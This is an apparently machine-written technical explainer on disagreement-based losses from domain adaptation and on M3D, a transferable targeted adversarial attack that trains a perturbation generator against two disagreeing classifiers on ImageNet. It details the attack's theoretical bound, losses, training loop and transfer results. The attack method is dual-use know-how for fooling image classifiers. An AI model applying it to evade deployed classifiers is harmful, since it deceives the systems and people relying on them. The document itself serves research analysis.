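For a pair of classifiers, the formula for $D_T$ divides the L1 distance between their predicted probabilities by the number of classes $K$. That distance is at most 2, so the largest possible gain per image is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with a thousand. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and reducing the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.5 on a single source image raises it by 0.68. A weight on $D_T$ that works for digits may therefore be far too small for ImageNet.

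### Why the L1 distance is a poor measure of disagreement

When all probabilities are 0 or 1, the L1 distance between two classifiers' outputs is 2 if their labels differ and 0 if they match, so half the distance, summed over examples, counts the disagreements. Saito and colleagues chose the L1 distance because of Ben-David's theory, which uses this count. They also tried the L2 distance, which uses squared differences, and found that it did not work well.

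When the outputs are less certain, the L1 distance doesn't reliably show whether the heads predict different labels. If one head outputs (0.51, 0.49) and the other outputs (0.49, 0.51), they predict different labels, but their L1 distance is only 0.04. The outputs (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) are 0.96 apart and predict the same label. (Dividing by $K = 2$ halves both distances.) A pair of heads that gave the second combination on every input would have 24 times the average distance of a pair that always gave the first, even though only the pair with the smaller distance would ever disagree on a label.

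A distance above 1 guarantees that the two heads predict different labels when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. For example, if one head is certain of "cat" and the other gives 0.19 to "cat" and 0.09 to each of the other nine classes, the distance is 1.62, but both heads predict "cat".

The L1 distance also gives a weak training signal on inputs where both heads are confident. With two classes, a small change in one score changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Training therefore mostly changes the heads' predictions on inputs where they were already unsure. The L1 distance can still work as a training loss, as the results with digits show.

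### Losses for a critic

A critic is trained to avoid one specific label, the label $y$ that the fixed classifier gives to the input. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) proposed simply reversing the sign of the cross-entropy and minimising $\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the critic's probability for $y$. Rosenfeld and Garg objected that a critic can make such a loss arbitrarily low and still agree with the fixed classifier almost everywhere.

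For example, on 100 shifted inputs, a critic that always gives $y$ a probability of 0.01 disagrees every time and has an average loss of −4.6. Another critic gives $y$ a probability of 0.99 on 99 of the inputs, but on the last one its score for $y$ is 1,000 below the highest score. Its average loss is lower, at about −10, although it disagrees on only one input.

Rosenfeld and Garg instead compare the score of $y$ with the average score of the other classes:

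$$\ell_{RG} = \ln\left(1 + \exp\left(z_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y} z_k\right)\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero, so a single input can't outweigh the rest. It is also convex in the scores, so when the critic is linear, every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. Divided by $\ln 2$, the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, because if the critic predicts $y$, then $z_y$ is at least as high as the average of the other scores and the divided loss is at least 1. In their experiments, it led to larger discrepancies than Chuang's and Pagliardini's losses did.

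Ginsberg and colleagues average the cross-entropy over all the classes other than $y$:

$$\ell_{G} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y} \ln p_k$$

Marchant and colleagues later proposed a loss that depends only on the probability of $y$:

$$\ell_{new} = -\ln(1 - p_y)$$

With two classes, all three losses are the same. With more, they can rank critics differently. Suppose the fixed classifier outputs "cat", and compare three possible sets of scores from the critic:

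| Critic's scores for cat, dog and owl | Critic's label | $\ell_{RG}$ | $\ell_{G}$ | $\ell_{new}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | cat | 1.70 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.5 | cat | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 0 | dog | 0.97 | 1.85 | 0.30 |

Only the last critic disagrees. But Ginsberg's loss is lower for the second critic, which still predicts "cat" while spreading more probability evenly over the other two classes. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is the same for the second and last critics because their dog and owl scores have the same average. Disagreement requires only one other class to score higher than $y$, but both losses reward raising all the other classes' scores together.

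### Why the two older losses can miss the best critic

Marchant and colleagues examined what happens when a critic minimises its loss perfectly. A surrogate loss is Bayes consistent if minimising it always optimises the true objective, which here is the disagreement discrepancy. The definition assumes unlimited data and a critic that can choose its scores freely for every input. Bayes consistency is a minimum requirement, since a loss that fails under these conditions can't be relied on with less data.

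Because the critic can treat each input separately, one can study a single input $x$. Let $\rho = p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ be the ratio of its probability density in the source data to that in the shifted data. If the weight is 1 and both reference labels are $y$, the critic minimises

$$-\rho \ln p_y + \ell_{dis}$$

where $\ell_{dis}$ is one of the disagreement losses. To maximise the true discrepancy, it should disagree whenever $\rho$ is below 1.

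The solution for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives every class other than $y$ the same probability, and the critic disagrees only if $\rho$ is below $K/(2K-2)$. Ginsberg's loss also gives the other classes equal probabilities, but its threshold is $1/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the thresholds are 0.556 for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 0.111 for Ginsberg's.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Best choice | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Ginsberg's loss |
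|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | disagree | agrees: 0.177 for $y$, 0.091 for each other class | agrees: 0.444 for $y$, 0.062 for each other class |
| 0.3 | disagree | disagrees: 0.043 for $y$, 0.106 for each other class | agrees: 0.231 for $y$, 0.085 for each other class |

Both losses therefore make the critic agree on group A above, where the ratio is 0.8 and it should disagree. On group B, where the ratio is 0.3, only Ginsberg's loss makes this mistake. With ten classes and a weight of 1, a critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only on group B and finds 21 of the 31 available points, while one that minimises Ginsberg's loss finds none.

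Marchant and colleagues use these thresholds to prove that neither loss is Bayes consistent with more than two classes. If some inputs have ratios between the threshold and 1, more data or better optimisation cannot close the gap between the critic's discrepancy and the best possible one. The problem gets worse with more classes. At 1,000 classes, the thresholds are about 0.5 for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 0.001 for Ginsberg's.

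Multiplying the disagreement loss by a constant also multiplies its threshold by that constant. Rosenfeld and Garg's original definition divides the loss by $\ln 2$, but Marchant and colleagues omit this factor. Including it raises the threshold for ten classes from 0.556 to just over 0.80, so the critic would narrowly disagree at a ratio of 0.8 but still agree at ratios between the threshold and 1. A factor of 1.8 for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, or 9 for Ginsberg's, would put the threshold at exactly 1. Reweighting could therefore remove the mismatch for a critic with complete freedom. A real critic has to compromise between inputs, and the same factor may then push it too far towards disagreement.

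### What the new loss changes

With $\ell_{new}$, the critic minimises $-\rho \ln p_y - \ln(1-p_y)$ at each input. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$-\frac{\rho}{p_y} + \frac{1}{1-p_y} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_y = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is above 1, $p_y$ is above one half and the critic must agree, as it should. If $\rho$ is below 1, more than half of the probability is left for the other classes. At $\rho = 0.8$, $p_y$ is 0.444, so the critic can assign the remaining 0.556 to one other class and predict that class instead. This loss doesn't penalise that disagreement, whereas the two older losses do.

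But the loss doesn't require disagreement either. If the nine other classes share the 0.556 equally, each gets 0.062 and the critic still outputs $y$. These are the same probabilities that minimise Ginsberg's loss. A critic can therefore minimise the new loss and still agree on all three groups in the example.

Marchant and colleagues' loss is Bayes consistent for two classes. They state that this holds for any number of classes, but the calculation above is a counterexample for ten. Their proof assumes that a critic outputs $y$ only if it gives $y$ a probability above one half. With ten classes, the most probable label can have a probability just above 0.1. The new loss therefore allows the best choice but doesn't guarantee it, while the older losses, at a weight of 1, rule it out for some inputs.

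The new loss may still do better in practice, possibly because of its gradients. As it lowers $p_y$, it raises the score of every other class at a rate proportional to that class's current probability, so the strongest alternative rises fastest and tends to pull away from the rest. Ginsberg's loss instead pushes the other classes towards equal probabilities. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss raises all their scores at the same rate, and the cross-entropy then lowers the strongest one most.

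However, the new loss isn't convex in the scores when there are more than two classes, so even a linear critic may end up in a poor local minimum.

### Pairs and limited critics

These theorems are about a critic that faces fixed labels. They don't cover a jointly trained pair, in which both sets of labels on the shifted data can change. A similar calculation for a single input shows that the L1 distance has a threshold too. Suppose both heads pay the cross-entropy for the source label $y$, and the distance has a weight of 1. The best solution makes one head certain of $y$. If the other head gives $y$ the probability $p$, the distance after division by $K$ is $2(1-p)/K$, and that head minimises

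$$-\rho \ln p - \frac{2(1-p)}{K}$$

The minimum is at $p = \min(K\rho/2, 1)$. With ten classes, both heads therefore assign probability 1 to $y$ at any ratio of 0.2 or more. They would agree completely at ratios of 0.8 and 0.3, whereas a pair that weighted errors and disagreements equally would disagree at both. A larger weight on the distance raises the 0.2 threshold.

In an attack, a perturbed image hardly ever occurs in the clean data, so its ratio is almost zero. If the classifiers could treat every image separately, all of these losses would favour disagreement on perturbed images. The thresholds matter again when a critic receives only features or scores, because a perturbed dog and a clean owl may have almost the same ones. The relevant ratio is then the ratio for those features or scores, which can be above or below the thresholds.

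Critics used in practice are also much more limited than those in the theorems. Marchant and colleagues studied unrestricted critics because no comparable theory exists for deep networks of a given architecture. The critics in their image experiments were linear layers, and experiments are needed to determine whether the new loss helps in that setting.

### Tests of the new loss

Marchant and colleagues compared the new loss with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of models and distribution shifts, covering 11 image datasets and classifiers from five training methods. They used a linear critic on each classifier's scores. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. A statistical test of the paired results gave $p = 1.8 \times 10^{-11}$, so this advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance.

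They also used the discrepancies to calculate Rosenfeld and Garg's upper bound on a classifier's error, which is the sum of the source error, the critic's discrepancy and a correction for sample size. The bound failed, meaning the true error exceeded it, most often for classifiers whose training had made source and shifted features hard to tell apart. Among these classifiers, it failed in 13 cases with the older loss and 6 with the new one. At the bound's strictest settings, both losses produced more failures than it should allow.

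In a second experiment, Marchant and colleagues attacked the bound. They perturbed 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the shifted images, with a budget of 4. They chose perturbations to make the classifier err, which raises the true error, and to make the critic agree with the classifier, which lowers the bound. After each of 20 steps, they trained the critic further on the perturbed images.

The new loss gave the highest discrepancy of the three in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in all cases with half the images attacked. In the detailed results, the attack worked against critics trained with the new loss, which should if anything have put it at a disadvantage. Some examples show what this meant for the bound:

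| Shifted data | Images attacked | True error | Bound, Ginsberg's loss | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 50% | 35.7% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 51.9% |
| Entity13 | 0% | 46.5% | 34.7% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Entity13 | 50% | 69.7% | 29.3% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 with changed contrast | 0% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 94.2% | 100% |
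| CIFAR-100 with changed contrast | 50% | 61.6% | 68.2% | 100% | 100% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. Entity13 groups ImageNet photographs into 13 broad classes, with different kinds of objects in the source and shifted data. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and warn against reading much into individual rows, but the rows show that a larger discrepancy has mixed effects. On the frost images, only the new loss kept the bound above the true error under attack. On CIFAR-100, the new loss gave a bound of 100%, which is valid but uninformative. On Entity13, all three bounds fell below the true error under attack, and only Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave a valid bound without an attack.

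In the third experiment, Marchant and colleagues applied Ginsberg's test for harmful shifts to medical records of heart-disease patients. The test trains a critic to disagree with a classifier on new, unlabelled data, and raises an alarm if the critic disagrees much more often than it would on data from the source distribution. The researchers kept the original five levels of severity because the losses would be identical with the usual two classes. Their critics were sets of decision trees instead of neural networks.

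They repeated the test 500 times for each sample size and measured the area under the ROC curve. The area is the probability that a shifted sample gets a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| New patients available | Ginsberg's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at any of the three sizes. The new loss has the largest advantage with few patients, and with 50 the older loss is already close to perfect. This is only one small dataset, but the new loss helped here with a very different kind of critic from the linear layers in the image experiments.

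## A bound on how often a perturbation fails against an unseen classifier

Zhao and colleagues justify their attack with an upper bound on its failure rate. They adapted the argument from domain adaptation, where nobody knows the correct labels of the shifted data. In a targeted attack, however, the attacker chooses the label that every perturbed input should get, and can count how often the substitute model fails to output it. The attacker still doesn't know how much the unseen model differs from the substitute.

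### The theorem and its proof

Let $Q$ be the distribution of perturbed inputs and $Z$ a sample of $n$ of them. Let $h_s$ be the substitute model, $h_b$ the unseen model and $f_t$ the function that labels every input as the target class, so that a model's disagreement with $f_t$ is the attack's failure rate on it. Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if both models belong to the hypothesis class $H$:

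$$\mathrm{dis}_Q(h_b,f_t) \le \widehat{\mathrm{dis}}_Z(h_s,f_t) + \sup_{h,h' \in H} \widehat{\mathrm{dis}}_Z(h,h') + \Omega$$

Hats mark rates measured on the sample. The right side is the sum of the failure rate on the substitute, the maximum model discrepancy on the perturbed inputs, and a sampling term $\Omega$, which accounts for the difference between the sample and the whole distribution.

Without sampling, the proof takes two lines:

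$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{dis}_Q(h_b,f_t) &\le \mathrm{dis}_Q(h_s,f_t) + \mathrm{dis}_Q(h_s,h_b) \\
&\le \mathrm{dis}_Q(h_s,f_t) + M_H(Q)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the triangle inequality. If the unseen model doesn't output the target class on an input, either the substitute also doesn't, and the input counts towards the substitute's failure rate, or the substitute does, and the two models disagree. The second line holds because both models belong to the class.

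Suppose the attack fails on 2% of perturbed images with the substitute, and no two classifiers in the class disagree on more than 10% of them. The attack then fails on at most 12% of images with the unseen model, before adding the sampling term. Out of 1,000 images, the attack fails on 20 with the substitute. In the worst case, it fails on the same 20 with the unseen model, and also on 100 of the other 980, where the two models disagree.

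This worst case can occur. In the earlier example with ten pictures, the attack failed against classifier A on two pictures, and A and B disagreed on five. The upper bound is therefore seven failures against B, and the attack did fail on seven pictures, because all five disagreements were on pictures where it had succeeded against A.

The proof requires only the largest disagreement between the substitute and any other classifier. The maximum over all pairs of classifiers can be twice as large, since two classifiers may differ from the substitute on different inputs. In the threshold example, the attack targets class 1 and moves every class 0 point by 0.25. It fails on 62.5% of points when the substitute's threshold is 0.5. Adding the maximum model discrepancy of 50% gives a bound of 112.5%, which is useless. But no threshold disagrees with the substitute on more than 25% of points, and adding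 25% instead gives 87.5%, the exact failure rate on the most resistant threshold.

### Disagreement on one distribution

The second line of the proof follows from the definition of a maximum. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the definition of the H-divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. But the step doesn't use a divergence, and every quantity in the proof refers to the perturbed inputs alone.

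An attacker who used the HΔH-divergence instead would have to add the two models' disagreement on clean data to the bound. Measuring disagreement directly on the perturbed inputs avoids this extra term.

The joint error $\lambda$ from Ben-David's bound disappears too, because the attacker measures the substitute's failure rate on the perturbed inputs. The function $f_t$ doesn't have to belong to the class either, and never would, since it mislabels nearly all clean images.

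### Why success on the substitute is not enough

According to Zhao and colleagues, most earlier targeted attacks reduced only the failure rate on the substitute. Such an attack can stop as soon as the substitute outputs the target class, and its loss doesn't depend on any other model's output. Two networks that agree on clean images may have different decision boundaries away from those images, so a perturbation can cross one network's boundary without reaching the other's.

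MIM, one of the attacks in their comparison, adds momentum to the iterative gradient method. With perturbations made on VGG-19, VGG-19 predicted the target class for 99.91% of images and ResNet-152 did so for 0.36%. The failure rates are 0.09% and 99.64%, so by the triangle inequality the two networks disagreed on at least 99.55% of the perturbed images. The maximum model discrepancy of any model class that contains both networks is at least as large. Further improving the attack on VGG-19 could have lowered the bound on failure against an unseen classifier by at most 0.09 percentage points.

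Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when the architectures differ, but it also occurs when they are related. MIM perturbations made on ResNet-50 succeeded on 3.39% of images against ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, and on 3.37% against DenseNet-121.

### Which models the bound covers

The theorem applies only if the unseen model belongs to the class, which Zhao and colleagues define as all classifiers that perform well on the task. They don't specify how accurate a classifier must be to qualify, and whether the bound is useful depends on that threshold.

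The bound's usefulness depends on whether the class includes adversarially trained models. With ResNet-50 as the substitute architecture, Zhao's own attack succeeded on 98.33% of images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 0.85% with an adversarially trained one, so the two networks disagreed on at least 97.48% of the perturbed images. If the class includes the adversarially trained network, the bound on the failure rate is at least 99.15%, which is correct but doesn't help the attacker. Excluding that network can make the bound much lower, but the bound then no longer applies to it. An attacker who knows nothing about the unseen model's training can't tell whether the class includes that model.

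The maximum also depends on the most unusual pair of classifiers in the class. *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that a supremum over the whole class may give a loose bound for complex models. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the average failure over a distribution of unseen models.

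### The losses used in training

The proof above counts labels, but Zhao and colleagues train with cross-entropy for the attack on the substitutes and L1 distance for the disagreement between them. They state the theorem for any "metric function", which has to obey the triangle inequality. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that L1 distance obeys it but cross-entropy generally doesn't.

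For example, suppose there are two classes, the substitute gives the target class a probability of 0.5, and the unseen model gives it 0.01. The unseen model's cross-entropy on the target class is 4.61. The substitute's is 0.69, and the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs, $-\sum_k p_{s,k} \ln p_{b,k}$, is 2.31. The supposed upper bound is the sum of the last two values, 3.00, which is less than the 4.61 it should limit.

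Some losses obey a weaker inequality, with a constant multiplying the right side. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) extends domain adaptation bounds to such losses and gives the constant as 2 for the squared loss. No constant works for the cross-entropy. If the substitute gives the target class probability $q$, the left side approaches $1/q$ times the right side as the unseen model's probability for that class approaches zero, and $q$ can be arbitrarily small.

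The L1 distance offers a way around this. If a model gives the target class a probability $p(t)$, its output is at a distance of $2(1-p(t))$ from a certain prediction of that class. The triangle inequality, divided by 2, then gives

$$1 - p_b(t) \le 1 - p_s(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|p_{b,k} - p_{s,k}\right|$$

for every input. A model that doesn't output the target class gives it a probability of at most one half, so the failure rate is at most twice the average of $1-p_b(t)$. If $1-p_s(t)$ averages 2% and half the L1 distance between any two members averages at most 10%, the attack fails on no more than 24% of images with the unseen model. That is twice the figure from counting labels, but both terms are now differentiable. Training with the cross-entropy is compatible with this version, because $-\ln p_s(t)$ is never smaller than $1-p_s(t)$.

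### The sampling term

Zhao and colleagues call $\Omega$ a minor term that attackers can usually neglect in optimisation. The full formula is in Zhao, Chu and colleagues, in *Supplementary for Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*:

$$\Omega = 2R_n(H) + 2R_n(H,H) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With the 49,950 images used to train the attack and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the bound.

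The other two parts are Rademacher complexities, one for the failures of single classifiers and one for the disagreements of pairs (here written $R_n(H,H)$). To define the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions, give each of the $n$ inputs a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$, and find the function $g$ that matches the signs best. The complexity is the average result over all random signs:

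$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

If the functions take the values 0 and 1 and can form any pattern on the sample, the best one is 1 wherever the sign is positive, which is on about half the inputs. The complexity is therefore one half. Each complexity then adds 1 to the bound, so $\Omega$ exceeds 2, although a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

Deep networks may come close to this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that many networks can fit random labels on their training images perfectly, and inferred that their Rademacher complexity is near its maximum. Admitting only networks that are accurate on clean data may lower the complexity on perturbed images, but the reduction is hard to measure. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes computing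 Rademacher complexity exactly as infeasible for state-of-the-art models.

An attacker who cares about one particular unseen model can avoid both complexities. Suppose the attacker perturbs $n$ new images, which neither the attack nor the unseen model's training has used. The triangle inequality also holds for the counts on this sample, so the unseen model's failure rate on it is at most the substitute's rate plus the maximum discrepancy on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true one, the true failure rate exceeds the sample rate by more than

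$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on which Zhao and colleagues tested their attack, this is about half a percentage point at $\delta = 0.05$. The complexities are necessary only if the bound has to hold for every member of the class at once.

The flexibility of deep networks still matters, because it can raise the discrepancy itself to 100%, however many images the attacker collects.

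### Perturbations from a trained generator

Zhao and colleagues train a generator, a network that turns clean images into perturbed ones. The sampling argument assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but during training the distribution changes with every update. The generator also adapts to the training images, so its failure rate on them may be lower than on new images.

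Domain adaptation has the same difficulty with learned features. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the bounds in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* for a fixed representation of the inputs. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) objected in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that researchers had used such results to justify algorithms that learn the representation.

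An attacker can easily avoid this problem by computing the bound on new images. Once training ends, the generator is fixed, so its outputs on new images are a proper sample from a fixed distribution. The objection applies to any value of the bound computed from the training images, but not to the success rates that Zhao and colleagues report, which come from images outside the generator's training set.

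### Why the computed sum is not a guarantee

Even with new images, an attacker can't compute the maximum model discrepancy, only the disagreement of a trained pair, which is usually lower. Suppose the pair disagrees on 10% of images but the true maximum is 30%. An attack that fails on 2% of images against the substitute could then fail on 32% against an unseen model, but the attacker would add 2% and 10% and get 12%.

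There are two reasons to expect a gap in Zhao's attack. Both classifiers come from the same pretrained network, with a few steps of extra training for one of them, so the pair may never reach disagreements that a different architecture would produce. The generator also trains to make this pair agree. When training stops, the pair has trained only briefly on the latest perturbations, and its low disagreement may reflect the generator's success against those two networks alone. The attacker could get a better estimate by freezing the generator and training new classifiers, from several architectures, to disagree on its outputs.

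Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues faced a similar problem when they adapted a program that labels parts of speech from financial news to biomedical abstracts. Finding the best classifier for distinguishing the two kinds of text is intractable, so they trained an approximate one to estimate the divergence. They cautioned that this doesn't give a valid upper bound on the error, but found it useful for comparing representations. The representation with the lowest error (21.6%) also had the smallest sum of training loss and estimated divergence (0.28). But random projections of the features had a smaller sum than the original features (0.48 against 1.80) and a much higher error (56.1% against 25.3%). The comparison is imperfect, since their sum leaves out the joint error, which has no counterpart in an attack.

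### What the bound supports

Although the attacker can't compute the bound exactly, it gives a sound reason to reduce the substitute's failure rate and the discrepancy together. Let $W$ be the attack's failure rate on the most resistant member of the class. Then

$$W \le \mathrm{dis}_Q(h_s,f_t) + M_H(Q) \le 3W$$

The left inequality is the theorem without sampling, applied to that member. The right inequality holds because the attack fails on the substitute at a rate of at most $W$, and any two members can disagree only where at least one of them doesn't output the target class, which is at most $2W$ of the inputs. The sum is therefore at most $3W$, so an attack that fails on at most 4% of images for every member has a sum of at most 12%. By the left inequality, an attack with a small sum must rarely fail on any member.

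The inequality also suggests a more direct way to estimate $W$, without measuring disagreement. The attacker could train a classifier to stay accurate on clean images and avoid the target class on perturbed ones. As with the trained pair, this would give only a lower estimate.

A large bound gives a developer no evidence of safety, because it is an upper limit on how often the attack fails, not on how often it succeeds. In the threshold example, with 0.6 as the substitute, the sum is 137.5%, yet the attack still succeeds on at least 12.5% of the points against every threshold in the class.

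## Finding perturbations on which the disagreeing classifiers agree

Zhao and colleagues' attack, M3D (short for "minimizing maximum model discrepancy"), aims to reduce both main terms of the bound, which are the failure rate on the substitute models and the largest disagreement between accurate classifiers. It trains a generator, which perturbs images, and two classifiers, which serve as the substitute models. The classifiers learn to disagree on the generator's images, while the generator learns to make both of them output the target class.

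### The generator

An iterative attack such as I-FGSM solves a new optimisation problem for every image, whereas a generator learns from a collection of images and then perturbs each new one in a single pass. Zhao and colleagues use a generator with the same architecture as in earlier generative attacks. The generator shrinks the image, processes it and enlarges it again.

The raw output, $F(x)$, may differ from the original image $x$ by any amount. A last operation brings it within the budget $\epsilon$:

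$$G(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\min\left(x+\epsilon,\ \max\left(W * F(x),\ x-\epsilon\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $W$ is a fixed smoothing filter that removes fine detail. The minimum and maximum limit the change to each value, and the outer clip keeps the result in the valid range. With a budget of 16, a pixel value of 120 becomes 136 if the smoothed output is 200, 104 if it is 50, and 125 if it is 125. A value of 250 can rise only to 255. The limit is part of the generator, so the generator is trained under it from the start.

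Each generator produces perturbations for one target class only.

### The three losses

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities from the two classifiers, $D_1$ and $D_2$. For clean images $x$ with true labels $y$ and a target class $t$, the losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_a &= \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_{1,t}(G(x)) - \ln p_{2,t}(G(x))\right] \\
\mathcal{L}_d &= \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \left|p_{1,k}(G(x)) - p_{2,k}(G(x))\right|\right] \\
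\mathcal{L}_c &= \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_{1,y}(x) - \ln p_{2,y}(x)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The attack loss, $\mathcal{L}_a$, is low when both classifiers give the target class a high probability on perturbed images. The discrepancy loss, $\mathcal{L}_d$, is the L1 distance between their outputs on the same images. The classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, measures their errors on clean images. The combined objective is

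$$\min_G \left( \mathcal{L}_a + \max_{D_1,D_2} \left[\mathcal{L}_d - \mathcal{L}_c\right] \right)$$

In practice, the generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$ and the classifiers minimise $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$.

Without the attack loss, the generator could leave every image unchanged, since two accurate classifiers agree on nearly all clean images. Without the classification loss, the classifiers could become inaccurate and disagree on every image, and no perturbation could make them agree. Without the discrepancy loss, the classifiers would not be trained to disagree, and the generator would attack two nearly identical networks.

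On perturbed images, the classifiers are trained only to disagree with each other, not to raise the attack loss or label the images correctly. When both confidently output the target class, they can disagree only if at least one of them moves away from it. Training them to disagree therefore makes the pair somewhat resistant to the current generator, and the generator must then learn perturbations that overcome this resistance.

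For the generator, the discrepancy loss adds little that the attack loss doesn't already require. By the triangle inequality, with a certain prediction of the target class as the third point,

$$\sum_k |p_{1,k}-p_{2,k}| \le 2(1-p_{1,t}) + 2(1-p_{2,t}) \le -2\ln p_{1,t} - 2\ln p_{2,t}$$

so $\mathcal{L}_d$ is never more than twice $\mathcal{L}_a$. A generator that brings the attack loss close to zero also makes the classifiers agree. The discrepancy loss probably matters mainly for training the classifiers.

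All three losses have a weight of 1, and Zhao and colleagues report no tests of other weights. Unlike Saito's formula, theirs doesn't divide the L1 distance by the number of classes, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't weaken it.

### One training round

Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled clean images and perturb them with the generator.
2. Run the perturbed images through both classifiers.
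3. Freeze the classifiers and update the generator to lower $\mathcal{L}_a + \mathcal{L}_d$.
4. Run the clean images through both classifiers.
5. Freeze the generator and update the classifiers to lower $\mathcal{L}_c - \mathcal{L}_d$.

Suppose the picture shows a cat and the target class is owl. The changes below are much larger than in a real round.

| Stage | $D_1$: cat, dog, owl | $D_2$: cat, dog, owl | $\mathcal{L}_a$ | $\mathcal{L}_d$ |
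|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| After the generator's update | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After the classifiers' update | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

At first, the attack works on $D_1$ but not on $D_2$. The generator then changes the perturbation so that both output "owl". The next classifier update increases their disagreement, and $D_2$ returns to "cat". In the next round, the generator has to make $D_2$ output "owl" again while keeping $D_1$'s output the same.

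The classifiers take only one step per round, so they follow the generator instead of finding the largest possible disagreement on its current images.

During training, Zhao and colleagues also rotated, flipped and recoloured the ImageNet images at random. The example command in their code goes through the images ten times in batches of 16. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) put the training time at about ten hours per target class.

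### How the two classifiers start

Both classifiers start from the same pretrained network, and exact copies might never separate. To make them differ, Zhao and colleagues first train one of them for a few more steps on ImageNet, which they explain in the supplement but not in the main paper. According to the instructions for their code, a single batch is enough. The two classifiers are therefore almost identical at first, and nearly all of their later differences have to come from the discrepancy loss. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare this with starting from two separately trained networks or from two architectures.

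### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison is with TTP, which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) proposed in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*. TTP also trains one generator per target class, but it uses a single fixed classifier and real images of the target class. The generator learns to make the perturbed images resemble the target images both in their overall distribution and in which images lie close to one another. M3D needs only the label of the target class.

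Zhao and colleagues used the same generator architecture as TTP and took the TTP results from the earlier paper. For each target class, they perturbed all 49,950 validation images from the other classes with a budget of 16.

Zhao and colleagues describe repeating this for each of the 1,000 classes and averaging the results. That would take 1,000 generators for each substitute architecture, or about 10,000 hours of training at the rate Liu and colleagues give. The generators Zhao and colleagues released cover ten classes, and their evaluation script tests the same ten, so the published averages probably cover ten target classes instead of 1,000.

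| Substitute architecture | Unseen model | TTP | M3D | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | DenseNet121 | 45.77% | 79.46% | 62% |
| VGG19 | ResNet152 | 27.18% | 68.41% | 57% |
| DenseNet121 | VGG19 | 58.90% | 92.73% | 82% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 57.11% | 90.06% | 77% |
| ResNet50 | VGG19 | 78.15% | 92.41% | 65% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet152 | 80.56% | 93.85% | 68% |

M3D did better than TTP in every combination, including the six that the table leaves out. As Zhao and colleagues emphasise, the improvement in percentage points is especially large when the substitute and the unseen model differ greatly, as with VGG19 and ResNet152. But TTP also failed most often there, so there were more failures to eliminate. M3D reduced TTP's failures by the smallest proportion when the substitute was VGG19 and by the largest when it was DenseNet121.

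TTP and M3D caused errors at similar rates, but more of M3D's errors were the target class. When TTP failed, it had often moved an image out of its true class without reaching the target class.

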